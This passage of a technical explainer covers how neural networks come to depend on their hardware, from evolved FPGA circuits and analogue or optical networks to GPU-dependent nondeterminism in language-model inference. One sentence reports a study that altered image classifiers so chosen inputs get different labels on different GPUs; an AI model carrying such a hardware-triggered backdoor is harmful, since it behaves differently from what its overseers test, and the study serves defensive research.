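F is nonlinear, which is enough to keep the layers from collapsing into one. OpenAI used TensorFlow, which switched off denormal numbers in operations other than matrix multiplication, so F acted on the results of those other operations.

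Ordinary networks rarely handle numbers this small, so the researchers had to scale their network's values down. The network took 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, passed them through two layers of 512 units and produced ten outputs, one for each digit. The program divided the first layer's outputs by 2¹²⁵, scaled the later biases to match, and multiplied the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. These steps would cancel in exact arithmetic. But 1 divided by 2¹²⁵ is 2m, so on the machine any first-layer output between −0.5 and 0.5 fell below m in size and became 0.

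The researchers trained the network with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and measures the score. It correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images, compared with 94% and 92% for a deep linear network trained in the ordinary way.

This comparison changes both the training method and the size of the numbers, and the post doesn't report how well evolution strategies do with numbers of ordinary size. But a better training method alone could at most find the best single layer, so rounding is plausibly the source of most of the gain. The experiment shows that a search can use rounding to do a task, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in networks whose designers haven't placed the numbers next to the threshold.

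The network did not depend on one particular chip either. A machine that applied F at the same points should give nearly the same results. On a machine that kept denormal numbers, the network would be almost linear again, and its accuracy should fall. A short description of the network, the linear layers together with F, predicts its behaviour, and the usual description fails only because it leaves F out.

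### Why gradient training seldom finds such effects

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Training then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation multiplies together the derivatives of all the operations between a weight and the output. Programmers take these derivatives from the ideal mathematics of each operation, ignoring the rounding that occurs when a computer performs it.

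The ideal derivative of the division by 2¹²⁵ in the experiment above is always 1/2¹²⁵, which implies that a larger input always gives a larger output. On the real machine, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 both give 0, and the output jumps when the input reaches 0.5. The derivative does not reflect this jump, so it provides no information during training about which values should fall below the threshold and which should stay above. OpenAI therefore judged it difficult or impossible to train a network by backpropagation to exploit the effect.

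Using the derivative of the rounded operation would not solve the problem, because that derivative is 0 below the threshold, equal to the ideal derivative above it, and undefined at the threshold. A search can detect the effect of crossing the threshold only by trying a change large enough to cross it.

Evolution strategies make changes of this kind. The method creates n copies of the network, adds a different set of random changes to the weights of each, and runs them all. If θ stands for the current weights, εᵢ for the random changes in copy i, σ for their size and Rᵢ for the copy's score, the new weights are

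θ + (α / nσ) × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + Rₙεₙ)

where α sets the size of the step. Changes that led to high scores pull the weights in their direction. The scores come from running the real arithmetic, so they include the effects of every number that became 0. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) recommended the method partly because it is simple and needs no backpropagation, but for the same reason it can find effects that are absent from the ideal mathematics.

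The two kinds of training can also produce networks with different sensitivities. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compared simulated humanoid walkers and found that those trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights much better than those trained by a gradient method. This makes sense because evolution strategies score altered copies of the network, and so favour weights that still do well when slightly changed. But the search varied only the weights and not the rules of arithmetic, so this tolerance gives no protection against a change in those rules.

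Gradient training can still make a system depend on its hardware, by compensating for a quirk rather than finding one to exploit. In the toy example, suppose the programmer's model omits q. The calculated derivative for b is then 0, so training leaves b unchanged and adjusts only a until the measured output is 1. If b starts at 0, training ends with a = 1 and the design works on any chip. But if b starts at 0.4 on the chip with q = 2, training ends with a = 0.2, and the design fails on the other chip just as the evolved one did. The quirks that training can compensate for are mostly tiny rounding errors on a digital machine, but they can be large on an analogue device.

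Researchers also train several networks and keep the one that scores best. Because they choose only by measured score, they could in principle favour a network that benefits from some detail of the machine. This search is far weaker than Thompson's, though, because it compares a handful of candidates and his run involved hundreds of thousands of tests.

### Evolving on several chips at once

Thompson called an apparatus that would expose circuits to a controlled range of conditions while they evolved the "Evolvatron". Thompson and Layzell (2000) put the idea into practice in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, using the same two tones as the original experiment. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the method in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a presentation for a course at the University of São Paulo.

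The experiment ran every candidate on four FPGAs at the same time. On each chip c, the circuit earned a score

E_c = (1/2T) × | sum of the outputs for 1 kHz − sum of the outputs for 10 kHz | − P_c

where T is the number of test tones and P_c is a penalty for an output that switched back and forth during a single tone. The candidate's overall score was the lowest of its four values of E_c. A circuit therefore gained nothing from an excellent result on three chips if it failed on the fourth, whereas an average would have given it partial credit.

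The search was simpler than in 1996. It kept only one circuit at a time, changed three randomly chosen settings, and undid the changes if the score fell. According to Silva and Floriano, the final circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature, although nobody could explain exactly how it worked. A circuit can evidently be robust without being easy to understand. If it works on many chips, it must rely on something they have in common, but an engineer may not easily recognize what that is.

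The use of four chips may not fully explain the result. Each cell in this experiment could also use a clock signal, so the circuit no longer had to keep time by the temperature-dependent speed of its own components. To isolate the effect of using four chips, researchers would need to evolve circuits with the same clock on a single chip and compare them with those evolved on four.

The toy example shows why such a resource could be important, and how requiring robustness can lower performance. Suppose the design has no a, so its output is just bq. The output is perfect with b = 0.5 on the chip with q = 2, and with b at about 0.67 on the chip with q = 1.5. The best compromise is about 0.57, which gives outputs of 1.14 and 0.86, each 14% off target. When a task can't be done without a quirk, requiring the same design to work everywhere lowers its best performance. If the experimenter supplies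 a stable alternative, such as a clock for timing, the requirement may not lower performance at all.

Searching for robust circuits also takes time. Loading a circuit took Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds, and because their chips were not truly identical, they could not speed up the search by dividing a population among them. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* removed much of the loading delay with a method that allows over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. Testing at different temperatures is harder to speed up, since a chip needs time to warm or cool before each test.

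An engineer can also accept the reliance and evolve a separate circuit for each set of conditions. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a logic gate that evolved at 27 °C and whose output became increasingly wrong as the temperature rose towards 180 °C. The researchers then evolved a new gate for 180 °C. To cover a wide range of temperatures, they proposed evolving several circuits, each for a small part of the range. This preserves whatever advantage a specialized circuit has, but the system must measure the temperature and switch circuits as it changes.

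A circuit evolved in simulation can't rely on the quirks of a real chip, but it can rely on the simulator's inaccuracies. Circuit simulators are designed for conventional circuits, and Layzell warned that unusual circuits evolved in one are unlikely to work when built, because real components in unusual arrangements behave very differently from the simulator's model of them.

### Conditions that the search never varied

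Testing on several chips removes reliance only on properties that differ among them. Suppose the toy example has a second quirk, r, so that the output is a + bq + cr, and r equals 2 on every chip in the test. The chips' different values of q still force b = 0, but a = 0.4 and c = 0.3 give a perfect output of 1 on all of them. On a later batch of chips with r = 1, the same settings give 0.7. In a real experiment, r might be a property of the chip model, the shared power supply or the instrument that measures the score.

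The number of chips also sets a limit. Each chip adds one equation that the settings must satisfy. If there are ten independent quirks, each with its own setting, then there are eleven unknowns including *a*, but four chips give only four equations. Many solutions that use the quirks therefore still score perfectly. They are harder to find than on a single chip, because the effects of the quirks have to balance on all four chips at once.

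Layzell recognized this limit in 1998, when he considered evolving systems amid deliberate disturbances so that they could cope with surprises. Experimenters would have expected, to some extent, any challenge that such a system learned to meet, because they had introduced it. Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms in steady environments, which tend to evolve efficient specializations, while general solutions appear only where conditions vary widely. Experimenters can keep some chips and conditions out of the search and test the finished circuit on them afterwards. A failure there would reveal reliance that was not reflected in the score, but a success would not show whether the circuit relies on a condition that was the same in both sets of tests.

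## Can what an analogue neural network has learned be copied to another device?

Thompson's evolved circuits lost fitness when he moved them to another part of the chip, but 100 more generations restored it. Repeating the search is less attractive for a neural network, because developers normally train a network once and then copy its weights to many machines. Digital weights are easy to copy because they are numbers in a file, but an analogue network holds its weights as physical settings, such as the currents that heat parts of a chip, and the same settings can have different effects on another device.

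### Computing with current, light and motion

A circuit can multiply a neural network's inputs by its weights and add the results without logic gates. Each input is a voltage, and each weight is a conductance, which measures how easily a component lets current through. The current through a component is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that meet on a wire add up. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 volts and conductances of 3 and 1 millisiemens produce currents of 0.6 and 0.5 milliamps, which add up to 1.1 milliamps. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton considers this more sensible than the digital method, which drives transistors at high power to represent each bit and needs about n² single-bit operations to multiply two n-bit numbers.

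*Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that does the same job with light. Each input is a laser signal with its own wavelength. The signals pass a row of tiny ring-shaped light channels, each of which diverts light of one wavelength. Heating a ring changes the wavelength it diverts, so the heating current controls how much of that ring's signal reaches a detector. That fraction is the input's weight, and the detector adds the weighted signals.

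A device can be trained without imitating multiplication and addition. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, trained a metal plate to classify images of handwritten digits. They turned each image into a force that varied over time, shook the plate with it, recorded the vibrations with a microphone, and used the rescaled recording as the next force. After three rounds of this, the system classified 87% of the images correctly. The plate did most of the computing. When they removed its contribution and trained only the digital rescaling, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

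### Why two devices of one design differ

An analogue network lacks the protection that digital gates give against small errors. A conductance that is 2% too high produces a current that is 2% too high, and the next component receives the error as part of the signal.

On the ring chip, small manufacturing differences mean that each ring needs a slightly different heating current to produce the same weight. Heat also spreads from one ring to its neighbours. In earlier work, Xu and colleagues found that a shift equivalent to a temperature change of 0.2 °C cut accuracy on handwritten digits from a theoretical 99% to 67%.

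Many other optical chips use Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half and recombine the halves so that they reinforce or cancel each other. The splitters do not divide the light exactly as designed, and the delays vary from chip to chip. These chips connect many interferometers in a mesh, where the errors accumulate as light passes from one to the next.

### Immortal and mortal computation

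Hinton calls digital computation immortal because the same weights run on any suitable machine, so the knowledge in them survives the loss of a computer if someone has stored a copy. In what he calls "mortal" computation, manufacturers allow large, unknown differences between devices, and a learning procedure finds settings that suit each one. Those settings are useful only on the device that learned them, so the knowledge in them is lost when that device is lost.

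Hinton argues that this loss is worth accepting because it could reduce energy use and manufacturing costs. Engineers made computers follow instructions exactly because a program used to be the only way to get a general-purpose machine to do a particular task. A machine that learns its task can adapt to irregularities in its own hardware, so it may not need parts that are as precise or use as much power. Hinton suggests that mortal computation may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. He does not calculate the savings, so this is a conjecture.

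Mortal computation also needs a suitable learning procedure. Backpropagation requires an exact description of the computation, which is unavailable if nobody knows the device's properties. Hinton's alternative, the Forward-Forward algorithm, gives each layer its own score, such as the sum of its units' squared activities. Training raises the score for real examples and lowers it for false ones, such as an image of a digit with the wrong label. Each layer can learn from its own activities, so an unknown component between two layers doesn't prevent learning.

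In Hinton's tests on handwritten digits, the algorithm reached an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation needed about 20 passes for a similar result. On small colour photographs, its best error rate with two layers was 41%, compared with 37% for backpropagation. These tests ran in software, so they show that the algorithm can learn, but not that it works on irregular analogue hardware.

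Hinton proposes using distillation to pass on a device's knowledge before the device fails. A new device learns to reproduce the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gave to wrong answers. Suppose the old device gives a badly written 7 a 90% chance of being a 7, a 9% chance of being a 1 and almost no chance of being an 8. The new device can learn from these probabilities that this 7 resembles a 1, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

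Distillation copies a network's function approximately, but not its weights. Mortal computation means that the weights rely on the hardware, so a particular set works on only one device. This does not imply the stronger claim that no usable abstract description of the system exists, since distillation assumes that the task can be specified by inputs and outputs, without mentioning the first device.

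In the abstract of his 2023 talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls this kind of education slow and painful. By contrast, thousands of identical digital networks can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes in their weights. Averaging works only if a given weight has the same effect in every copy, which is not true of mortal devices. Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, even though it uses a lot of energy.

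### A circuit that trains itself

Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, built an analogue network that learns without a digital model. Its connections are transistors that act as adjustable resistors, and a voltage G on each transistor sets its conductance. The apparatus contains two copies of the network. Both receive the same inputs, but in the second copy the apparatus nudges the output towards the correct answer. Each transistor then changes its own G in proportion to

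V_F² − V_C²

where V_F is the voltage across the transistor in the free copy and V_C is the voltage across its twin in the nudged copy. When the output is right, the two copies agree and learning should stop.

In practice it did not stop, because small errors in the components kept changing the settings. Near a solution G\*, the researchers describe the change as

dG/dt = −M(G − G\*) + B

Here G lists the settings of all the connections, M describes how strongly training pulls them back towards the solution, and B is a constant bias for each connection. Some combinations of settings can change without affecting performance on the current task. Training doesn't correct these changes, so the bias moves the settings until they reach a physical limit.

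This drift damaged the network's memory. When the researchers alternated between two tasks, training longer on one made the network worse at the other, although a perfect network would have settled on values that suited both. An analogue network can therefore lose what it has learned while the device still works.

The imperfection was nevertheless simple to describe. The researchers measured the biases in a network with two adjustable connections and put them into their equation, which closely predicted the average error at different rates of switching between tasks. They also introduced a training method, "overclamping", that greatly reduced the effects of bias without requiring a model of the particular device.

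### Physics-aware training

Another approach keeps backpropagation and uses a digital model to supply the derivatives. Engineers could train such a model entirely on a computer and copy the resulting settings to the device, but the model's predictions never match the device exactly. This difference is the simulation-reality gap, and it can grow quickly in a network with many layers. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Wright, Onodera and colleagues illustrate the growth with a layer and a nearly perfect model of it:

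real layer: f(x) = 2x^1.1

model: g(x) = 2.01x^1.1

The model is wrong by 0.5% after one layer. The second layer raises that error to the power 1.1 and adds another 0.5%. The total error is about 3% after five layers and more than 30% after twenty.

Errors also build up during training, because each step starts from the settings the previous step produced, and there may be 100,000 steps or more. Wright and colleagues consider this the larger problem, because a model accurate enough to predict the device's outputs can still make the training go wrong.

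Their method, physics-aware training, repeats five steps:

1. Feed a training example and the current settings into the real device.
2. Let the device produce its output (the forward pass).
3. Compare the measured output with the correct one to find the error.
4. Use the digital model to estimate how each setting affects the error (the backward pass).
5. Change the settings in the direction that should reduce the error.

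A made-up example shows why an inaccurate model can be good enough for the fourth step. Suppose a device outputs 0.9θ, where θ is its one adjustable setting, but the model predicts 1.1θ. The target is 1, and θ starts at 1. Training on the model alone starts from a predicted output of 1.1, so it lowers θ to 0.91. The real device then outputs 0.82, further from the target than at the start. Physics-aware training instead uses the device's measured output, 0.9, which is too low. The model overestimates the effect of θ but has its direction right, so training raises θ until it reaches 1.11 and the device outputs 1.

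Wright and colleagues tested physics-aware training on an optical system that identified seven spoken vowels from measurements of their resonant frequencies. They encoded the measurements and the adjustable settings in the colours of a laser pulse, sent the pulse through a crystal that mixed the colours, and used the result to prepare the next pulse, for five rounds. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy. Training on the digital model alone reached at most about 40% on the device, although the model was very accurate and included the noise.

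They also trained an electronic circuit to classify 93% of handwritten digits correctly. A hybrid of digital and optical layers reached 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital part alone. But the method still needs a digital model during training, so any large savings in energy or time would come only when the trained device is in use. The method is not always necessary either. Researchers have successfully trained large analogue electronic networks in simulation, because manufacturers can control how such electronics are made and engineers can simulate them accurately.

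Zhao, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design*, show how long it can take to build the model for a new device. Their optical chip has about 10,000 regions whose effect on light they can adjust by shining a pattern onto the chip. Collecting the data for a digital model of the chip took about 43 hours. Physics-aware training then took 10 to 20 minutes for each new function, such as sending four beams to different outputs. The model includes a fixed distortion that the researchers could describe well enough to use, although, as with Thompson's circuit, they could not identify its physical cause.

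### Why a perfect fit transfers badly

Physics-aware training tunes the settings to one device, including its defects. In the made-up example, the setting of 1.11 gives only 0.89 on a second device that outputs 0.8θ.

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, explain when such a fit makes transfer worse. Suppose one chip's manufacturing error shifts its output by a, and training cancels the shift with a correction of −a. On a second chip, whose own error is b, the total error becomes b − a. If the two errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the average squared error is

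average of (b − a)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Without the correction it would have been σ². The first chip's correction is just another random error on the second chip.

Training can often cancel only part of the error. If f is the fraction it can cancel and L is the average loss with no correction, the expected losses are

on the training chip: (1 − f)L

on another chip: (1 + f)L

The formula applies to small errors centred on the intended design. Its prediction for the gap between the two losses agreed with the researchers' simulations when manufacturing variation was low, but became less accurate as the variation increased.

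Every chip in this study was simulated. The network processed two photons, or particles of light, in six channels, and one of its tasks was to apply a chosen matrix to its input. At one moderate level of variation, training on a single chip reduced the relative error on that chip to about one part in a million. The same settings gave an average error of 0.131 on 1,000 unseen chips. When the researchers instead drew new chips at every step of training and minimized the average loss, the error on unseen chips was 0.085. This error is about a third lower because search relies less on a property that varies while it runs, but it is still far above the error on the single chip.

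Xu and colleagues seek a similar benefit without sampling chips. Their method, sharpness-aware training, looks for settings at which small changes do little harm. It minimizes

L + α × ‖∂L/∂Θ‖

where L is the ordinary loss, Θ stands for the settings, and α controls the penalty for sensitivity to small changes. Calculating the penalty directly would be expensive. The method instead moves the settings a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original settings.

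Xu and colleagues tested sharpness-aware training on a physical 4 × 4 array of rings. They used a deliberately crude model, which assumed that the relation between current and weight measured in one ring held for all the others. They report that settings trained with this method can move between devices without losing accuracy, and that in simulation, settings trained on a single device are especially prone to losing accuracy when moved. When Bashir and colleagues applied the method to their own simulated chips, it gave an error of 0.104, lower than training on one chip but higher than training over many. The method improved transfer in both studies, but it did not prevent all loss of accuracy on Bashir and colleagues' harder task.

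### Correcting many chips at once

Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, examined how much of the correction a group of chips can share. They also used only simulated chips, each a three-layer mesh of interferometers for classifying handwritten digits. They first trained settings for an ideal device, then made a single shared correction by adjusting those settings to work well on average across 80 imperfect chips.

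To personalize it, they trained 40 of those chips further and recorded how each one's settings changed. Sixteen typical patterns of change accounted for much of the difference between chips. They then fitted a rule that predicts a new chip's mixture of these patterns from its responses to 32 fixed test signals, so the new chip needs no training of its own. They tested all three versions on the same 30 unseen chips.

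| Settings | Mean accuracy | Worst chip | Standard deviation across chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for an ideal device and copied directly | 80.4% | 60.2% | 9.2 points |
| With one correction shared by all chips | 92.7% | 89.2% | 1.3 points |
| With an added chip-specific correction | 93.4% | 90.5% | 1.2 points |

The shared correction improved all 30 chips and accounted for about 95% of the total gain. The chip-specific correction improved 27, usually by a small amount. Gao and Zheng conclude that most of the mismatch is shared.

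A shared correction can help the two made-up devices because the model's prediction is too high for both. The model predicts an output of 1.1θ, but the devices produce 0.9θ and 0.8θ. Setting θ to about 1.17 gives outputs of 1.06 and 0.94, within about 6% of the target of 1, whereas the setting from the model alone gives 0.82 and 0.73.

But Gao and Zheng built some of the shared error into their simulation. A pattern that was identical on every chip supplied about a quarter of the variance in the delay errors. Another half came from eight patterns that every chip had in different strengths, so a chip's individual errors were easier to predict from a few tests. The rules for rounding the settings and for interference between neighbouring parts were also the same on every chip. Training over 80 chips may also have produced settings that tolerate errors in general, as well as correcting the common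 ones. The 95% figure therefore does not measure how much of the error on manufactured chips is shared.

The comparison also omits full retraining of each test chip. If retraining could raise accuracy well above 93.4%, more of the mismatch would be specific to individual chips than the table suggests.

### How mortal are the weights?

The simulations count against a strong reading of mortal computation, which holds that weights learned for one device are useless on another. In Gao and Zheng's study, even the uncorrected settings gave 80% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%, and a single correction recovered most of the accuracy lost in the move. But their starting settings came from an ideal model, so the study does not test whether settings adapted to one chip's defects transfer to another chip. Bashir and colleagues tested this and found a much greater loss.

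How much a loss matters also depends on the task. Bashir and colleagues trained their simulated network to tell genuine banknotes from forgeries. At a high level of variation, the settings trained over many chips averaged 98.1% accuracy, although the fidelity between the actual and intended optical circuits was only 0.587, where 1 is a perfect match. The network's answer is whichever of two scores is higher, so an error changes the answer only if it reverses their order. This task therefore relied little on the exact hardware, even though the hardware varied substantially. The same optical changes would ruin a task that required an exact quantum operation.

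But Hinton's proposal concerns devices that differ more from one another than most of these simulated ones, because it aims to save money by allowing large differences. As Bashir and colleagues increased the variation, shared settings eventually failed too. At one level of variation, training over many chips gave an average error of 0.027 for a standard two-qubit quantum operation called CNOT, compared with 0.191 for training on one chip. At four times that level, every method gave an average error above 0.5. How mortal the weights are therefore depends on how much variation manufacturers allow. An engineer would have to weigh the savings from looser manufacturing against the cost of correcting each device, and neither study measured these.

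### Large models fixed in hardware

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building very large networks permanently into hardware. Foundation models are networks, such as those behind chatbots, that people use for many tasks with little or no extra training. One such model can serve many users until its successor appears, perhaps a year later, so manufacturing a device that runs only that model could be worthwhile.

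A digital version already exists. The company Taalas has wired the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B into a chip, which reportedly runs about ten times as fast as a graphics processor on about a tenth of the power. Nobody can change the weights on this chip, but they are not mortal, because the same weights also run on other digital machines.

Wright and colleagues want to go further and compute with the physics of an analogue material. In their main example, light passes through a block of glass whose fine internal structure encodes the weights. They estimate that a block with a trillion weights would use about 100 microjoules per run, compared with about 1 joule for digital electronics. They have not built one, and they warn that their estimates for the surrounding equipment may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They favour light partly because its movement through glass is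 relatively independent of other physical processes, which makes a design easier to simulate.

No simulation will match the finished glass exactly, so Wright and colleagues suggest placing a small digital network before or after it to correct the errors. Engineers can train this network once for all copies of the block if they behave alike, but each copy may need its own network if they differ. Gao and Zheng studied the same division between shared and chip-specific correction, but the glass has far more weights and they are much less adjustable. Because the finished glass cannot change, it can't learn to compensate for its defects as Hinton's mortal computer can. Wright and colleagues therefore also consider leaving a small fraction of the weights adjustable, and cite Hinton's argument that low power use may justify device-specific settings.

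They also suggest a use for differences between copies. A digital program could learn which of thousands of slightly different blocks is best at each kind of problem and send those problems to that block. The program would then rely on those particular blocks and need retraining when someone replaced them.

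## Do the weights of a digital neural network fix what it computes?

The same digital weights can run on many machines, but they do not always produce the same output. The weights determine which numbers a machine multiplies and adds, but not the order of the additions or how many digits the machine keeps after each one, and both affect rounding. Usually only the last digits of a result change. In a language model, though, this occasionally changes a word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

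### From a sum to a different sentence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a token with score s gets a probability proportional to e^s. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so in exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce the same text.

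Each score is the result of a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform these sums with small routines called kernels. A software library contains many kernels for the same multiplication and selects one according to the type of GPU and the size of the job. One kernel might add 4,000 products from first to last, while another adds four groups of 1,000 and combines the totals. The two kernels round at different points, so their results can differ.

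The usual number format, 16-bit bfloat16, makes these differences larger. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that bfloat16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and only 7 for the digits. Seven bits divide the range between one power of 2 and the next into 128 steps. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are therefore 16/128 = 0.125 apart, so a score can be 20.25 or 20.375 but nothing in between.

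Suppose one kernel computes 20.30 for token A and 20.32 for token B before the final rounding. These round to scores of 20.25 and 20.375, so the program chooses B. A second kernel adds in a different order and computes 20.32 for A and 20.31 for B. These round to 20.375 and 20.25, so the program chooses A. The sums changed by at most 0.02, but each score changed by 0.125. If both sums had been 20.30 or slightly less, both scores would have been 20.25, and the program would have needed a tie-breaking rule.

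*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs in which a model with the same weights and the same preceding text gave different probabilities for the next token. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. In the first run, "know" was about 1.13 times as probable as "have", which matches a gap of 0.125 between their scores, since e^0.125 is about 1.13. The two scores were therefore apparently one bfloat16 step apart in the first run and tied in the second. The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", so the model computed the rest of each answer from different text.

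### Why one server gave eighty answers

Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, in the wording of Feynman's birthplace.

Timing is a popular explanation for such differences, but it normally doesn't apply when a language model generates text. In some GPU kernels, many cores work at once and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions can change from run to run. Thinking Machines points out that a language model normally uses none of these kernels when it generates text. As a check, it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

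The cause was the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. In another test, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products as large as a million. Repeating either calculation reproduced its result exactly.

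Batch size matters because kernels are designed to keep all the cores busy. When a batch has many rows, each core can calculate whole sums on its own. When it has few, most cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end.

Thinking Machines solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms of each sum in the same order however many requests are in the batch. Matrix multiplication and a step that rescales the network's internal values both needed new kernels. So did attention, in which the network combines information from earlier tokens, and this was the hardest of the three. An ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens among four cores in groups of 250, but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new kernel uses groups of a fixed size, such as 256, so it always divides 1,000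 tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the kernels were slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version built into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and one in the deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

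### Repeats, batches and chips

People use "deterministic" for three different properties. A system f(x; h, e) is repeatable if it gives the same output whenever the input x, the hardware h and the environment e are the same. It is batch-invariant if changing the batch size, which is part of e, does not change the output, and reproducible across GPU types if changing h does not change the output.

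Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested these properties separately on six text-to-image models. They fixed the prompt and the seed, a number that determines all the random choices. Exact repeats always gave the same image, pixel for pixel. But generating the image in a batch of eight instead of alone changed nearly every image in most of the models. Changing the type of GPU had about as large an effect.

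In one model, HiDream-O1, the batch had no effect on the image in two number formats but changed it in a third. Whether a model is batch-invariant therefore depends on the number format and the kernels as well as the weights. Most of the changed images fit the prompt as well as the originals did, but a few were visibly worse, particularly those containing digits.

Batch-invariant kernels like those from Thinking Machines make results repeatable and independent of the batch, but they can still give different results on different types of GPU.

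### What changes from one GPU to another

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, illustrate the difference with a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. Squaring the entries and adding the results should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905, because the two GPUs used different kernels, which grouped the additions differently. Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model corresponds to a family of very similar functions, and that the hardware determines which of them runs. They also altered image classifiers so that chosen inputs received different labels on different GPUs.

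The choice of kernel can be partly accidental. Some software times several versions of a kernel on the GPU it is running on and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on three types of GPU. It selected the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the selection changed for one of the nine sizes, because two versions were almost equally fast.

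Even the same kernel can give different results on two GPUs, because their circuits add differently. Modern Nvidia GPUs contain tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia does not publish their exact arithmetic, but Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the arithmetic in *Hawkeye* by giving the tensor cores carefully chosen numbers. To add 16 products to a running total, the A100's generation of GPUs first adds eight to the total and then adds the other eight, keeping 24 binary digits. The H100's generation adds all 16 in one step and keeps 25. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

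Cooper and colleagues measured how often such differences change the text. They ran three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, using bfloat16 and temperature 0. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. They also found that one model's standard prompt included the date, so runs on different days could produce different text for reasons unrelated to the hardware.

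These percentages are high even though the top two tokens rarely have close scores. At a typical position, the best token scored between 4 and 19 higher than the second-best, depending on the model. The gap was less than 0.1 at about 1% of positions. Changing the GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063, which is enough to change which token is chosen only when the gap is already small.

A rough calculation from these figures shows how rare swaps add up. If 1% of gaps are below 0.1 and small gaps are spread evenly, about 0.6% are below 0.063. Half of the changes widen the gap instead of closing it, so about 0.3% of tokens should swap. If p is the chance of a swap at each token, the chance of at least one swap in a text of L tokens is

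1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.003, the chance of divergence is about 59% for a text of 300 tokens and 95% for one of 1,000. Long texts therefore usually diverge somewhere, although more than 99% of individual choices would have been the same on either GPU.

### Different text, similar accuracy

These results show that a model's computation can vary with the hardware it runs on. A model relies on particular hardware only if its accuracy falls when it moves to different hardware, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

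Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They used temperature 0 and measured how much accuracy varied among the set-ups. AIME'24 contains 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
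| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figures are standard deviations in percentage points, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups is larger. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. On AIME'24, the length of their answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation in accuracy and length almost disappeared.

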